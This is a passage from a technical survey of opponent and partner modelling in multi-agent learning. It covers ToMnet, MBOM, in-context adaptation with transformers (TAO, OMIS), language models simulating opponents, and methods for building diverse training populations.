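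$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad P(a_t = a) = G(z_t)(a)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action and $o_t$ is everything else it observed in that round, including the result. If $F$ and $G$ never change, the learner is formally a fixed policy whose input is its whole history. The learner is unfamiliar if no agent in the training population responded to its history in a similar way.

An observer that discards the order of past episodes, as ToMnet does with its summed embedding, can't tell such policies apart. A simple learning rule shows what this costs. Win-stay/lose-shift repeats the last action after a win and switches after a loss. Suppose the agent plays left or right, each past episode is a single round, and the observer has seen four of them:

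| Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, won | Right, lost | Left, won | Left, lost | Right |
| Left, won | Left, lost | Right, won | Right, lost | Left |

Both rows contain the same four episodes, so their vectors have the same sum:

$$f(\text{right, won}) + f(\text{right, lost}) + f(\text{left, won}) + f(\text{left, lost})$$

The observer has to make the same prediction in both cases, although the agent will do opposite things. If both rows are equally common, the observer's best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. An agent that tosses a fair coin in each round could also produce these four episodes, and for that agent 50% is correct.

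An observer that keeps the order does much better. Suppose it starts out thinking win-stay/lose-shift and the fair coin equally likely. All three transitions fit win-stay/lose-shift, and a coin would match them by chance only one time in eight. The posterior probability of win-stay/lose-shift is therefore $8/9$, and the observer gives the correct next action a probability of

$$\frac{8}{9} \times 1 + \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.94$$

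Its loss is 0.06 nats. As with the alternating agent, more data doesn't help an observer that cannot represent the pattern.

ToMnet processes each episode step by step, so it loses only the order *between* episodes. It could learn the rule if all four rounds belonged to one episode. When an agent's learning carries over between episodes, a simple fix would be to give the network each episode's number, or to use a recurrent network or a transformer that reads the episodes in sequence.

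### Model-based opponent modelling

An observer that only fits past behaviour will lag behind a learning agent, even if it takes the order of that behaviour into account. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, MBOM, that tries to predict how an opponent's behaviour will change by simulating how the opponent would improve against the agent modelling it.

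Before meeting a test opponent, the ego agent trains against a varied set of opponents. From the records of these games, MBOM learns an environment model, which predicts the next state and the rewards, and a level-0 opponent model, which predicts the opponent's action from the current state. During play, it repeats four steps:

1. It fine-tunes the level-0 model on the opponent's actual recent actions.
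2. It searches for the opponent's best reply. In the environment model, it tries out sequences of opponent actions a few steps long, with the ego agent responding as if the level-0 model were correct, and keeps the actions that earn the opponent most.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the level-0 model on those best replies, which gives a level-1 model. Repeating the search against an ego agent that expects level 1 gives level 2, and so on.
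4. It mixes the models according to how well each predicted the opponent's recent actions, and the ego agent plays against the mixture.

To set the weights in step 4, MBOM applies Bayes' rule after each of the opponent's actions, treating each level as a hypothesis. It averages the resulting probabilities over the last ten steps, with more weight on recent ones, so the mixture can follow an opponent that changes.

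Yu and colleagues tested MBOM in two competitive games against three types of opponent. In the Triangle Game, two players move among three landmarks, and in One-on-One, the ego agent is a goalkeeper facing a shooter. Fixed opponents kept their policies. Naive learners continued to train during the test with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reasoning learners also continued to train, and chose their actions using a model that predicted the ego agent's move. The table compares MBOM with Meta-MAPG, the best of the earlier adaptive methods tested, and with an ego agent that uses only PPO.

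| Game and opponent | MBOM | Meta-MAPG | PPO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Game score, fixed | −1.2 | −2.0 | −13.3 |
| Triangle Game score, naive learner | −1.7 | −5.8 | −18.4 |
| Triangle Game score, reasoning learner | −2.8 | −6.1 | −20.5 |
| One-on-One wins, fixed | 59.5% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| One-on-One wins, naive learner | 51.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| One-on-One wins, reasoning learner | 64.2% | 31.1% | 25.8% |

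Without the higher-level models, MBOM did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against learners, so simulating improvement helped. Whether MBOM predicted the learning correctly is less clear. A version that fine-tuned its higher levels on random actions instead of best replies also beat the version without them, so some of the benefit may come from mixing several different opponent models. Yu and colleagues also note that the naive learner corresponds to none of the simulated levels, and that the weights didn't always settle on the expected level for the other two kinds of opponent.

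The opponents were also only partly unfamiliar, because the fixed opponents and the naive learners' starting policies came from the same ten training runs as the opponents MBOM trained with, saved at other points. The naive learners were new mainly in that they kept learning. MBOM also has to know an opponent's goals to work out that opponent's best reply. In a zero-sum game it can reverse the sign of its own reward, but if the opponent's goals were unknown, the simulation would be misleading.

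A method that makes a wrong assumption about how other agents learn can do worse than one that makes no assumption. When the ego agent was the prey fleeing from three reasoning learners, Meta-MAPG and two other methods that try to anticipate learning did worse than PPO alone. MBOM did better than all of them.

### Scoring play, forecasts and beliefs separately

To test whether a model has inferred how its opponent learns, a researcher needs to know the opponent's internal state. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested language models this way in a 50-round game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse.

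The opponents were programs. The simple ones chose randomly with a fixed bias, used win-stay/lose-shift, or used Q-learning. The others formed a hierarchy. ToM0 estimates how likely the language model is to choose 1. ToM1 allows for its opponent being a ToM0 that is learning about it, and ToM2 also allows for a ToM1. In each round, the program's code gives the exact probability that it will choose 1 and the probability it assigns to the language model choosing 1, which is its belief. The researchers could therefore score a language model's payoff, forecasts and reports of the opponent's beliefs separately, using mean squared error for the last two.

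A player who tosses a coin every round breaks even on average against any opponent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, lost 13.5 points per match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned it to give the best reply to the opponent's action, using recorded games against six of the programs, including ToM2. Its payoffs rose to +2.3 as seeker and −1.2 as hider. Coin tossing has a standard error of about 1.6 points over 20 matches, so both results are within the range expected from coin tossing. The fine-tuned model may have learned to predict ToM2, or it may only have become harder for ToM2 to predict.

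The results were similar for opponents left out of training. Another version of the model learned to predict the opponent's next action, and a fixed rule turned its predictions into moves. Its average payoff against ToM3, ToM4 and ToM5 rose from −9.4 to +0.3. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored between −2.0 and +3.1 against ToM3 at three points in training, but there was no score from before training for comparison.

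GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was a harder opponent. The model fine-tuned on best replies earned 1.9 points against GPT-5.4 as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider, which means GPT-5.4 found it in about 65% of rounds. The version trained by reinforcement learning lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider, although it won more than 33 per match in both roles against win-stay/lose-shift. Its training had taught it to exploit one simple rule but did not prepare it for a very different opponent.

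The model could play better without forecasting well. After similar fine-tuning that also taught it to write down a prediction before acting, its forecast error on six recorded games fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering 50% would have given an error of only 0.052. Payoff is a crude measure of forecast accuracy in this game because forecasts of 51% and 99% call for the same move.

The researchers next fine-tuned the model directly on the opponent's true action probabilities. They also gave it a specification of the opponent that included its type, its parameter settings, and the names and starting values of the quantities it tracks, but not its update rule or current state. The table shows the forecast errors for two separate sets of 60 new matches.

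| Training on action probabilities | Test matches | Specification at test | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First set | Yes | 0.081 |
| With specification | First set | Yes | 0.010 |
| With specification | Second set | Yes | 0.012 |
| With specification | Second set | No | 0.052 |
| Extra training, always with specification | Second set | No | 0.049 |
| Extra training, specification half the time | Second set | No | 0.034 |

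An error of 0.010 means the forecasts were typically off by about 10 percentage points. Without the specification, they were off by about 23 points, or 18 after training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt. So the model had learned to predict an opponent whose type was stated, but had much more trouble working out the type from the game.

The mixed training improved forecasts of ToM1 and ToM2 but worsened forecasts of ToM0. The ToM2 forecasts were still not clearly better than always answering 50%. Every opponent in the table was a ToM0, ToM1 or ToM2, in both training and testing, so these errors are for new games against known learning rules. One could test an unseen rule by training the forecaster on ToM0 and ToM1 and scoring it on the Q-learning program, with only the history as input.

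GPT-5.4 also had more trouble inferring an opponent's beliefs than using them. When it had the exact update rules and kept its own record of the opponent's state, 52 of 54 forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability. When it had only the history, its forecast error over 24 matches was 0.064. The error was 0.059 when it was also asked to report the opponent's belief, a difference small enough to be chance. The beliefs it reported were less accurate than always answering 50%, with an error of 0.027 compared with 0.013.

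In another test, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the belief with the true one. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions instead of 36. A predictor trained specially on such games had an error of 0.019 in the 24 matches, so the history contained useful information that GPT-5.4 failed to extract. However, that predictor had learned a suitable prior from many opponents of the same kinds.

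Asking a model to state its prediction before it acts does not reliably improve its play. It raised GPT-5.4's payoff as hider against ToM2 by 9.0 points per match, but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff against win-stay/lose-shift by more than 26 points in both roles. Checking that the action follows from the prediction does not ensure that the prediction is good. One version of the smaller Qwen model passed that check more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were worse than always predicting 50%.

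These results come from one game with two actions, and newer models may do better. The method would work in other games as long as the opponent's code is available. However, a single probability is a poor target for some learners. Xie and colleagues found that two opponents with the same current action probability can respond differently to the same next event, because a ToM2 tracks 37 numbers. Also testing an observer's forecasts several rounds ahead would therefore help show whether it has learned an update rule.

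### When both sides adapt

In hide-and-seek, the program's update rule stayed the same whatever the language model did. But when two agents train together, how each one learns can change how the other learns. Weis and colleagues studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players score 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

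Each learning agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against simple agents with random rules. A simple agent's rule consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Win-stay/lose-shift is one such rule. The learning agents learned to cooperate with one another, but they ended in mutual defection if the simple agents were left out of training or if the learning agents were told at the start of each game whom they faced.

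Weis and colleagues explain the result by training the agents in stages. An agent trained only against the simple agents learned to identify its opponent's rule during the game and switch to the best response. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. Two extortionate agents were then trained against each other, and their attempts to steer each other moved both towards cooperation.

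Adapting well in context can therefore make an agent easier to exploit, because its opponent can predict how it will adapt. This kind of influence can also lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to influence how another was learning in a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters had changed the first agent's payoffs so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, and both agents ended up cooperating in every run.

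With a more standard learning algorithm, pairs of extortionate agents first moved towards cooperation, but depending on the random seed, some later returned to defection. The learning agents played only against learners trained by their own method. Pairing agents trained with the paper's two algorithms would show whether they can infer an unfamiliar way of learning.

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, prove that a builder who skips that inference and just assumes that the other agent learns sensibly doesn't thereby secure cooperation. They call a learner consistent if, over the whole game, it earns nearly as much as the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Many different update rules meet this condition. Consistent learners can settle into outcomes that are bad for both, and in their proof the researchers describe populations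 in which a newcomer could not learn to do better even from unlimited recordings.

Loftin and colleagues then add a stronger assumption, that any two members of the population cooperate well with each other. A newcomer can still fail, because the members may rely on an arbitrary handshake. Suppose they use their first $k$ moves to signal their preferences, and fall back on a cautious learning rule if the partner's moves don't fit the code. With $N$ actions, there are $N^{2k}$ possible openings for the pair. If all are equally likely and the newcomer has seen $M$ of them, the handshake fails with probability

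$$\frac{N^k - 1}{N^k} \times \frac{N^{2k} - M}{N^{2k}}$$

With two actions and a five-round handshake, a newcomer that has seen none of the 1,024 openings has a 97% chance of failing the handshake, and one that has seen half of them has a 48% chance. After a failed handshake, the partner still learns sensibly, but in the worst case the newcomer never finds out what the partner requires.

Recordings of the members playing one another can solve this problem, and the newcomer doesn't need to learn to predict whole games from them. Loftin and colleagues propose that the newcomer imitate a member only until the pair has begun to cooperate. It then commits to a strategy to which the partner's best response gives the partner about the same payoff as before. A consistent partner will find a response nearly that good, whatever its update rule. Imitating for fewer rounds takes much less data, because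 when each player has two actions, every extra round multiplies the number of possible histories by four.

The guarantee covers the partner's payoff but not the newcomer's. The method also requires the preferences of the agents in the recordings, which a builder will rarely have when those agents are people.

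## Adapting to a stranger from recent play with transformers

The Hanabi agents that Nekoei and colleagues retrained needed millions of games to adapt to a partner whose policy never changed. An ego agent that will meet a new opponent for only twenty games needs a faster method. In-context adaptation does the slow learning beforehand, usually with a transformer, a network that reads a sequence and can draw on any earlier part of it when it predicts what comes next. The procedure has four steps:

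1. Assemble a set of training opponents and train a best response to each, usually by reinforcement learning.
2. Record games between each opponent and its best response.
3. Train a transformer on the records. Its input is some recent play by one opponent plus the current situation, and its target is the action that the best response to this opponent took. For an observer, the target is the opponent's own next action.
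4. In use, freeze the weights. After each game, add the new play to the input and drop the oldest.

The transformer never receives the opponent's name, so it has to work out from recent play which response fits. Let $D$ be the recent play, $s$ the current situation and $\pi^*_k$ the best response to training opponent $k$. By the same argument as for an observer trained on log loss, the lowest training loss comes from

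$$\pi(a \mid s, D) = \sum_k P(k \mid D)\,\pi^*_k(a \mid s)$$

This amounts to drawing one opponent from the posterior and playing the best response to it, which statisticians call posterior sampling. Posterior sampling isn't always the best plan. Suppose a goalkeeper faces one of two equally likely shooters, one who always shoots left and one who always shoots right. Diving the correct way saves every shot, diving the wrong way saves none, and standing still saves 60%. The trained network dives each way half the time and saves 50%. It never stands still, because neither best response in the training data includes standing still.

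### Transformer Against Opponents

Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, applied this procedure to two games. In Markov Soccer, two players on a small grid try to carry a ball into each other's goal, with a reward of 1 or −1. In Particleworld Adversary, two agents under the network's control try to reach a target landmark and keep an opponent away from it. The opponent can see two landmarks but doesn't know which is the target.

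Transformer Against Opponents (TAO) has an encoder that reads the opponent's play and a decoder that chooses actions. The encoder trains first, on two tasks. In the first, it embeds a game by some opponent, and a small extra network uses the embedding to predict the same opponent's actions in another game. In the second, it learns to give similar embeddings to games by the same opponent and different embeddings to games by different opponents. The decoder then learns to reproduce the actions of the best response to the opponent, using the encoder's output and the current game.

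When the system is in use, its context window holds the opponent's last five games, and the encoder reads 20 consecutive steps from each. These records include the opponent's own observations and rewards, which someone building such a system often won't have.

For each game, training used 2,000 recorded episodes against each of five opponents. In 90% of these episodes, the ego agent played the best response to that opponent, and in the rest it played the best response to a different one. In testing, the opponent changed every 50 episodes without notice. Jing and colleagues divided eight opponents into five seen and three unseen in three different ways, and the table gives average returns for one of these divisions. LIAM, an earlier method, learns its embedding by reconstructing the opponent's observations and actions from the ego agent's. Prompt-DT receives samples of the ego agent's successful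 play instead of samples of the opponent's play.

| Method | Soccer, seen | Soccer, unseen | Particleworld, seen | Particleworld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.43 | 0.65 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| TAO without the encoder's separate training | 0.41 | 0.42 | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| LIAM | 0.23 | 0.47 | 33.5 | 17.1 |
| Prompt-DT | 0.39 | 0.20 | 22.5 | 25.0 |

TAO got higher returns against unseen opponents than against seen ones, but the two groups differ in strength, so this doesn't show that it modelled the unseen opponents better. Comparing methods against the same opponents is more useful. In Particleworld, TAO and LIAM did equally well against seen opponents, but TAO's return against unseen opponents was more than twice LIAM's.

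The unseen opponents were fairly similar to the training opponents, though. In the original division, two of the unseen soccer players were scripts that guard their goal until they have the ball, then either attack or evade exactly as a training script does. The third learned by self-play with the same algorithm as one of the training opponents, but for twice as many games. In Particleworld, one unseen opponent picks one of the two landmarks or the midpoint between them at the start of each game and heads straight there. One training opponent always picks a landmark and another always picks the midpoint, so in any single game the unseen opponent behaves exactly like one of these two.

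Jing and colleagues also measured how many games each method needed to reach a target return. Against unseen opponents, TAO needed 3.8 games in soccer and 3.7 in Particleworld, compared with 17.7 and 16.7 for Prompt-DT. The soccer figure is hard to interpret if a single win is enough to reach the target, because an agent that wins a quarter of its games without adapting would need four games on average. A plot of returns against the number of games since the opponent last changed would show adaptation more directly.

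Returns against unseen opponents fell when the context window grew from five games to ten or twenty, probably because the longer window more often included the previous opponent's play. When the opponent changes every 50 games, a five-game window contains some of the previous opponent's play 10% of the time, and a twenty-game window 40%.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Jing and colleagues prove that TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling under two assumptions. The first is that the network fits the training distribution perfectly for every context. This is a strong assumption in the first games against a new opponent, because most training contexts came from games in which the ego agent already played the right response, while a deployed agent starts by playing wrong ones. The second is that the situations in the context don't depend on the opponent. In soccer they do, since an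 attacker spends more time near the goal. This dependence probably does little harm, because it gives the network additional evidence about the opponent.

If the opponent $A$ is one of the training opponents, the posterior then settles on it, or on others that act identically in the situations observed. If $A$ is not among them, the posterior settles on

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

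This is the training opponent whose actions are closest to $A$'s, on average over the situations in $D$. (The paper prints the two policies in the opposite order, but its proof minimizes this quantity.) For a stranger, convergence therefore means settling on the closest training opponent, even if the match is poor. Switching to a safe policy when no training opponent is a good match requires a separate check.

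### Adding look-ahead search

An overlapping team extended the method in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They trained one transformer with three outputs. The actor proposes the ego agent's action, the imitator predicts the opponent's, and the critic estimates the ego agent's future reward. All three depend on the current game and short extracts from the last three games.

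Before each move, the system, OMIS, considers every legal action. For each action, it simulates the next few steps of play three times, with the actor and the imitator choosing the moves. It uses the critic to value the position each simulation reaches, then averages the results. OMIS takes the action with the best average if that average is large enough, and otherwise follows the actor. The simulation needs the rules of the game. A version that learned them from recorded games did somewhat worse, but still better than the actor alone.

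Search could also solve the goalkeeper's problem. If the imitator predicts each shot half the time, simulation shows that standing still, which the actor would never choose, saves more shots than diving. But three simulations per action are too few to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

The games were Predator Prey, in which the ego agent flees from three predators; Level-Based Foraging, in which players must cooperate to collect some of the food; and Overcooked. For each game, one algorithm designed to produce varied players generated twenty opponents, ten for training and ten for testing. The unseen opponents therefore came from the same process as the seen ones. OMIS scored higher than the earlier methods at every mixture of seen and unseen opponents.

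Unusually, Jing and colleagues also reported how accurately the imitator predicted the opponents. The last column of the table gives the average divergence from an unseen opponent to its nearest training opponent, calculated from the pairwise divergences in their appendix.

| Game | Accuracy, seen opponents | Accuracy, unseen opponents | Divergence from nearest training opponent, per action |
|---|---|---|---|
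| Level-Based Foraging | 63.1% | 56.3% | 0.67 nats |
| Overcooked | 79.8% | 64.4% | 1.01 nats |
| Predator Prey | 60.4% | 46.4% | 1.68 nats |

Jing and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy small, but in Overcooked the error rate rose from 20% to 36%. As a share of the accuracy on seen opponents, the loss was 11%, 19% and 23%, which ranks the games in the same order as their divergences. Three games are too few to establish a relationship, but one would expect this ranking if the imitator relied on similar training opponents. The study doesn't show how much the context helped with unseen opponents. Giving the imitator another opponent's history as a control would measure that.

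Jing and colleagues prove that search improves on the actor, but only against the opponent that OMIS has recognized. If OMIS has matched a stranger to the wrong training opponent, the search optimizes against the wrong player. A rival method that combined the same actor with a tree search and a scripted opponent model had a similar problem, and did worse than the actor alone in Overcooked and in some of the Predator Prey tests.

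### How many games it takes to tell two opponents apart

When two opponents differ in most situations, a transformer could tell them apart within one game. The two most similar training opponents in Level-Based Foraging differ by 0.41 nats per action. An ideal observer starting from even odds needs $\ln 99 = 4.6$ nats of evidence to be 99% sure which one it faces. That takes about 11 actions on average, and a game can last 50 steps.

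Two of TAO's soccer scripts are harder to distinguish because they behave differently only when they have the ball. Both chase the ball by the shortest route when they don't have it. Once they get it, one heads for the goal and the other runs away from the ego agent.

Suppose the attacker steps towards the goal with probability 0.8 when it has the ball, the evader does so with probability 0.4, and each keeps the ball for four moves. If the opponent is the attacker, the average evidence per possession is

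$$4\left(0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6}\right) = 1.34 \text{ nats}$$

An ideal observer therefore needs 3.4 possessions to be 99% sure. The table shows how many games that takes, which depends on how often the ego agent lets the opponent get the ball. The last column gives the observer's confidence if it can use only the last five games and they contain an average amount of evidence.

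| Games in which the opponent gets the ball | Games needed for 99% | Confidence with a five-game window |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 97% |
| 20% | 17 | 79% |
| 5% | 69 | 58% |

With a five-game window and a strong ego agent, the observer's predictions stay close to chance however long the match lasts, because each possession leaves the window before the next one occurs. TAO would do even worse, because it uses only 20 steps from each game, and those may not include the possession.

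This ignorance does little harm as long as the opponent rarely gets the ball, but it matters if knowing the opponent would let the ego agent play differently and score more. The ego agent could then give the ball away on purpose to observe the opponent. If each giveaway loses 0.3 points and knowing the opponent adds 0.05 points per game afterwards, the 3.4 possessions lose about 1 point, which takes about 20 games to recover. Giving the ball away is therefore worthwhile against an opponent who stays for 50 games, but not against one who leaves after ten.

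TAO and OMIS can't learn from their training targets to give up reward for information, because the ego agents in the recordings were playing responses prepared in advance and had no reason to do so. Posterior sampling tries different responses while it is uncertain, but this helps only if those responses lead to situations where the opponents act differently.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, trained a transformer on recordings that contain exploration. For each training opponent, they started a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch and recorded its whole learning history, including early mistakes. The transformer learns to continue such histories, so it imitates the process of improving against an opponent as well as the final response. It will explore roughly as that algorithm did, mostly through random variation rather than by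 seeking out situations that reveal how the opponent plays.

Li and colleagues generated their training opponents in two ways. Some had random action probabilities at every decision point. Others were intermediate strategies from algorithms that gradually approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Training began with opponents far from equilibrium, which are easy to exploit, and moved on to those near it.

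In the experiments, the trained model exploited unknown opponents without updating its weights. How much it can gain depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper earns 1 point per round against someone who always plays rock, but no strategy earns more than 0 on average against someone who chooses evenly at random. Each training opponent plays one fixed strategy, so the training population includes no opponents that learn from game to game.

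### Language models that simulate the opponent

More recent work replaces the specially trained transformer with a general language model. Researchers no longer need to assemble training opponents, and the model predicts how people and programs behave from what it learned in its training text.

Giving a language model the history of play may not be enough for it to adapt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate a price 20 times, with all their earlier negotiations in the input. In most of the 49 pairings of prompts, a player's results in the last five negotiations were about the same as in the first five. In the hide-and-seek study, GPT-5.4 also failed to extract useful information from the history.

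Liu and colleagues therefore separated predicting the opponent from choosing a message. One language model reads the past negotiations, summarizes the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. Another proposes five strategies and writes a message for each. The two models then simulate the rest of the negotiation after each candidate message, and the ego agent sends the one with the best simulated result. This is a form of fictitious play in which a model's imitation of the opponent's average behaviour replaces the count of past moves.

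To encourage exploration, the instructions also tell the simulator to predict the response that favours the ego agent when the opponent's response is uncertain. Suppose the ego agent is a buyer that can pay up to 63 dollars, and it is unclear whether the seller would accept 46. The simulator predicts that the seller will accept, so the buyer offers 46 and sees how the real seller responds. This is risky because an outright rejection ends the negotiation with nothing for either side.

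Liu and colleagues tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as the ego agent, each in four roles, against Gemini 2.5 Flash. It improved results more than any alternative in 11 of the 12 cases. But each case had only ten runs, and some of the leads were far smaller than the statistical error. Asking one model to do all the simulation within a single answer was less effective in 11 of the 12 cases, and sometimes worse than no simulation.

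As the history grew, the simulator agreed more often with the real opponent about which message would work best, which is direct evidence that it adapted. But the opponents were all language models, so a language model had a good prior for them. People may be harder to simulate because language models tend to overestimate how rational people are.

Liu and colleagues prove that the error in a simulated result is at most the sum of the simulator's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. Suppose each prediction is off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. Over five turns, the bound allows an error of 0.5 in a result that ranges from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore useful for long negotiations only if the simulator is very accurate.

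Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) added more structure and retrieval from stored play in *SOM*. After each of the opponent's actions, a language model writes down what might have led to it. The system turns this into a graph that runs from observations, through guesses about the opponent's beliefs, to the action. It merges steps that mean the same thing and keeps those that recur most often. To predict the next action, the model works through the graph one step at a time, and at each step it retrieves the most similar examples from its stored reasoning about this opponent.

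Cao and colleagues tested these parts in a version of the number-guessing game in which the target was 80% of the average. The opponents were copies of GPT-4o that reasoned in writing before choosing a number. Each row of the table adds one part to the version in the row above.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With direct links from observations to action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
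| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With removal of rare steps | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With retrieved examples | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the graph. Retrieval raised the win rate by 0.07, which is less than the uncertainty of 0.11 in the final figure. The links in the graph are only guesses about what influences the opponent, and Cao and colleagues say they haven't verified that the links are causal.

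In principle, retrieval suits the soccer problem better than a window of recent games, because it can bring back the one possession from thirty games ago. But in this system, the store holds examples only from correct predictions, so it stays empty if the model never predicts an opponent correctly. The system also needs a separate store for each opponent, which requires knowing when the opponent has changed.

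The stored knowledge is useful to other models. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, won 7% of its games against the GPT-4o opponent, but 31% when given the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built up about that opponent. Because the knowledge was about that same opponent, the result isn't evidence about new ones.

### Updating the weights instead

The alternative is to keep training the network during play. OMIS scored higher than three methods that do this, including the model-based method of Yu and colleagues, and its results varied less. Jing and colleagues argue that a few games give too little data for reliable updates. However, their test favoured fast adaptation because the opponent changed every 20 games, so it gives little evidence of how the methods would compare against an opponent who stays for thousands of games.

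Over a long match, continued training has an advantage because it can move the network towards behaviour that no training opponent showed. Consider an observer that has settled on the nearest training opponent and loses 1 nat per action as a result, about the average divergence in Overcooked. Compare it with one that starts from nothing and counts the opponent's actions separately in each situation, adding one imaginary observation of each of the six actions. If the opponent always does the same thing in a given situation, the counting observer's total loss after $n$ visits is

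$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \ln\frac{i+6}{i+1} = \ln\binom{n+5}{5}$$

This is 6.1 nats after six visits and 6.7 after seven, so the counting observer is ahead from the seventh visit on. But it has to visit every situation seven times, and Overcooked has a huge number of them. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to others, so it needs less play, but an update can also spoil predictions that were already good.

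Freezing the weights also ensures that the deployed network is the one the builder tested. A reasonable compromise is to adapt in context at first, save the games, and update a copy of the network once there are enough of them. The copy should replace the original only if it predicts later games better.

### Recognition or generalization

Jing and colleagues describe the results of TAO and OMIS as generalization to unseen opponents. The networks could also get these results through recognition, by matching the stranger to an opponent from training and playing the response they learned for that opponent.

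TAO trained on only five opponents and OMIS on ten, so both probably rely on recognition, which is what the convergence theorems describe. The regression transformers of Raventós and colleagues memorized their tasks until the number of training tasks reached the thousands, though counts of opponents and tasks aren't directly comparable because one opponent provides many different situations. Another sign of recognition is that TAO did worse when trained without the task of telling opponents apart than without the task of predicting their actions.

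OMIS may not need to recognize the opponent to play well. Its returns declined only slightly when the opponent changed every two games, even though at least two of the three past games in its context then usually came from earlier opponents. It may have identified opponents from the current game, or its responses may have worked against most of them.

In Particleworld, TAO and LIAM did equally well against seen opponents, but TAO did better against unseen ones. This is the best evidence for generalization, though recognition alone could also explain it if TAO was better at matching a new opponent to the most similar one it had seen.

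A network could do more than recognise familiar opponents by combining parts of different ones. One of TAO's other splits of the soccer players into seen and unseen opponents comes close to testing this. If the split numbers the players in the order the paper lists them, the training scripts included one that chases the ball and attacks and another that guards the goal and evades, while the unseen scripts paired chasing with evading and guarding with attacking. A network that can only match whole opponents would mispredict about half of each unseen script's behaviour. TAO's average return was 0.55 against the unseen opponents and 0.51 against the seen ones, which is encouraging, but the unseen average includes a third opponent, and returns also depend on how strong the opponents are. Separate prediction scores for play with and without the ball would show whether TAO had combined the parts.

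A more general test uses log loss. Let $P_k(\tau)$ be the probability that training opponent $k$ would take all the actions in a stranger's record $\tau$, given the situations it faced, and let $w_k$ be the prior weight of $k$. An ideal recognizer's total loss satisfies

$$-\ln \sum_k w_k P_k(\tau) \;\ge\; \min_k\left[-\ln P_k(\tau)\right]$$

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. A recognizer therefore never predicts a stranger better than the single best-fitting training opponent does. If a network's total loss is lower than that, it must be doing something more. With a short context window the test is less strict, because the network can match different training opponents at different times. OMIS's imitator already outputs the necessary probabilities, so researchers could run this test on recorded games.

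## Whether a broader training population closes the gap

TAO and OMIS could match an unfamiliar opponent to only a few known ones, and the obvious remedy is to train on a larger and more varied set of agents. This does little harm to an ideal observer's predictions. Doubling the population with agents the observer will never meet adds at most 0.69 nats to its total log loss, while leaving out a kind of agent it does meet can add that much on every action.

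Real networks have limited capacity and training time, though, and agents can vary in endless ways that don't affect anyone working with them. Nearly all the experiments on breadth train ego agents and measure their task scores, so they provide little direct evidence of how well an observer would predict the same unfamiliar agents.

### How to build a population

Most methods first create a population of partners or opponents, then freeze their weights and train one ego agent to play with members drawn from that population. The methods differ in how they vary the members.

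| Method | How the members come to differ | What mainly varies |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) | Self-play runs from several random seeds, with copies from the start, middle and end of training | Skill |
| Maximum entropy training (MEP) | A bonus when the population as a whole spreads its choices over many actions | Actions in a given situation |
| Trajectory diversity (TrajeDi) | A bonus when a member's course of play departs from the population's average | Sequences of actions |
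| Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) | Random rewards for events such as picking up an onion | Preferred jobs |
| Adversarial diversity | A penalty for playing well with other members' intended teammates | Conventions |

FCP is simple, but it doesn't ensure that different seeds lead to different strategies. MEP and TrajeDi reward differences in behaviour directly, but some differences, such as which route a cook takes to the onions, may not affect what a teammate should do. HSP produces cooks that prefer different jobs, but a designer has to list the events that can earn rewards in each game.

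Adversarial diversity looks more promising, because a partner that plays badly with someone else's teammate presumably needs a different kind of help. But a partner can also lower that score by sabotaging anyone who doesn't act like its intended teammate. The method can also overlook partners that an ego agent ought to practise with. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, use a game in which both players choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff:

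| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

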